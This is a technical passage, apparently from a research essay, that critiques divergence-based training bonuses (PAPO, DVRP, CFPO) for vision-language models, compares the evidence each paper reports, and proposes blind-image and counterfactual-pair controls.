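The factor r − 1 is zero when the image makes no difference, so the bonus does not change a line that comes entirely from a language prior. The factor is 0.1 when r is 1.1 and 2 when r is 3. When r is below 1, the factor is negative, and the update makes the token even less probable with the image than without it. The bonus therefore strengthens whatever dependence on the image the model already has, including its misreadings. The same is true of any method that maximizes a KL divergence between the outputs with and without the image, because the divergence is at its minimum, with zero slope, when the two outputs agree.

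Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether the method works in practice, so they would also have to run other tests on the trained models. The table lists what the papers on the three divergence methods report.

| Method | Evidence besides accuracy with images | Blind test or image swap on the new model | Blind-training control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Errors sorted by hand, attention maps, text questions with an irrelevant image | No | No |
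| DVRP | Examples of reasoning, blind tests of GRPO and DAPO models | No | No |
| CFPO | Examples of reasoning | No | No |

Attention maps show that models trained with PAPO attend more to image tokens and prominent objects, as the objective encourages, but attending to a label doesn't guarantee reading it correctly. In the test with irrelevant images, Wang and colleagues added pictures of pure noise to MMLU-Pro, a set of text-only questions. The 3B model scored 40.7% after PAPO and 39.3% after GRPO, so some of PAPO's gain at that size may have nothing to do with vision. At 7B the scores were almost equal, at 50.6% and 50.8%.

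If a model trained with PAPO still answered many questions correctly without images, the bonus would not have removed its shortcuts. A low score without images would be harder to interpret, because PAPO trains the model to respond differently to blacked-out images, and the model may simply have become worse at handling them. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because both images are intact, so the model can't earn credit by reacting to black squares.

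A single GRPO run on completely black images could serve as the blind-training control for both GRPO and PAPO. Masking a black image changes nothing, so r is always 1 and PAPO without its entropy terms becomes ordinary GRPO. If a model learns more from its training images with PAPO than with GRPO, PAPO's lead over the blind run should be larger than GRPO's, especially in pair accuracy.
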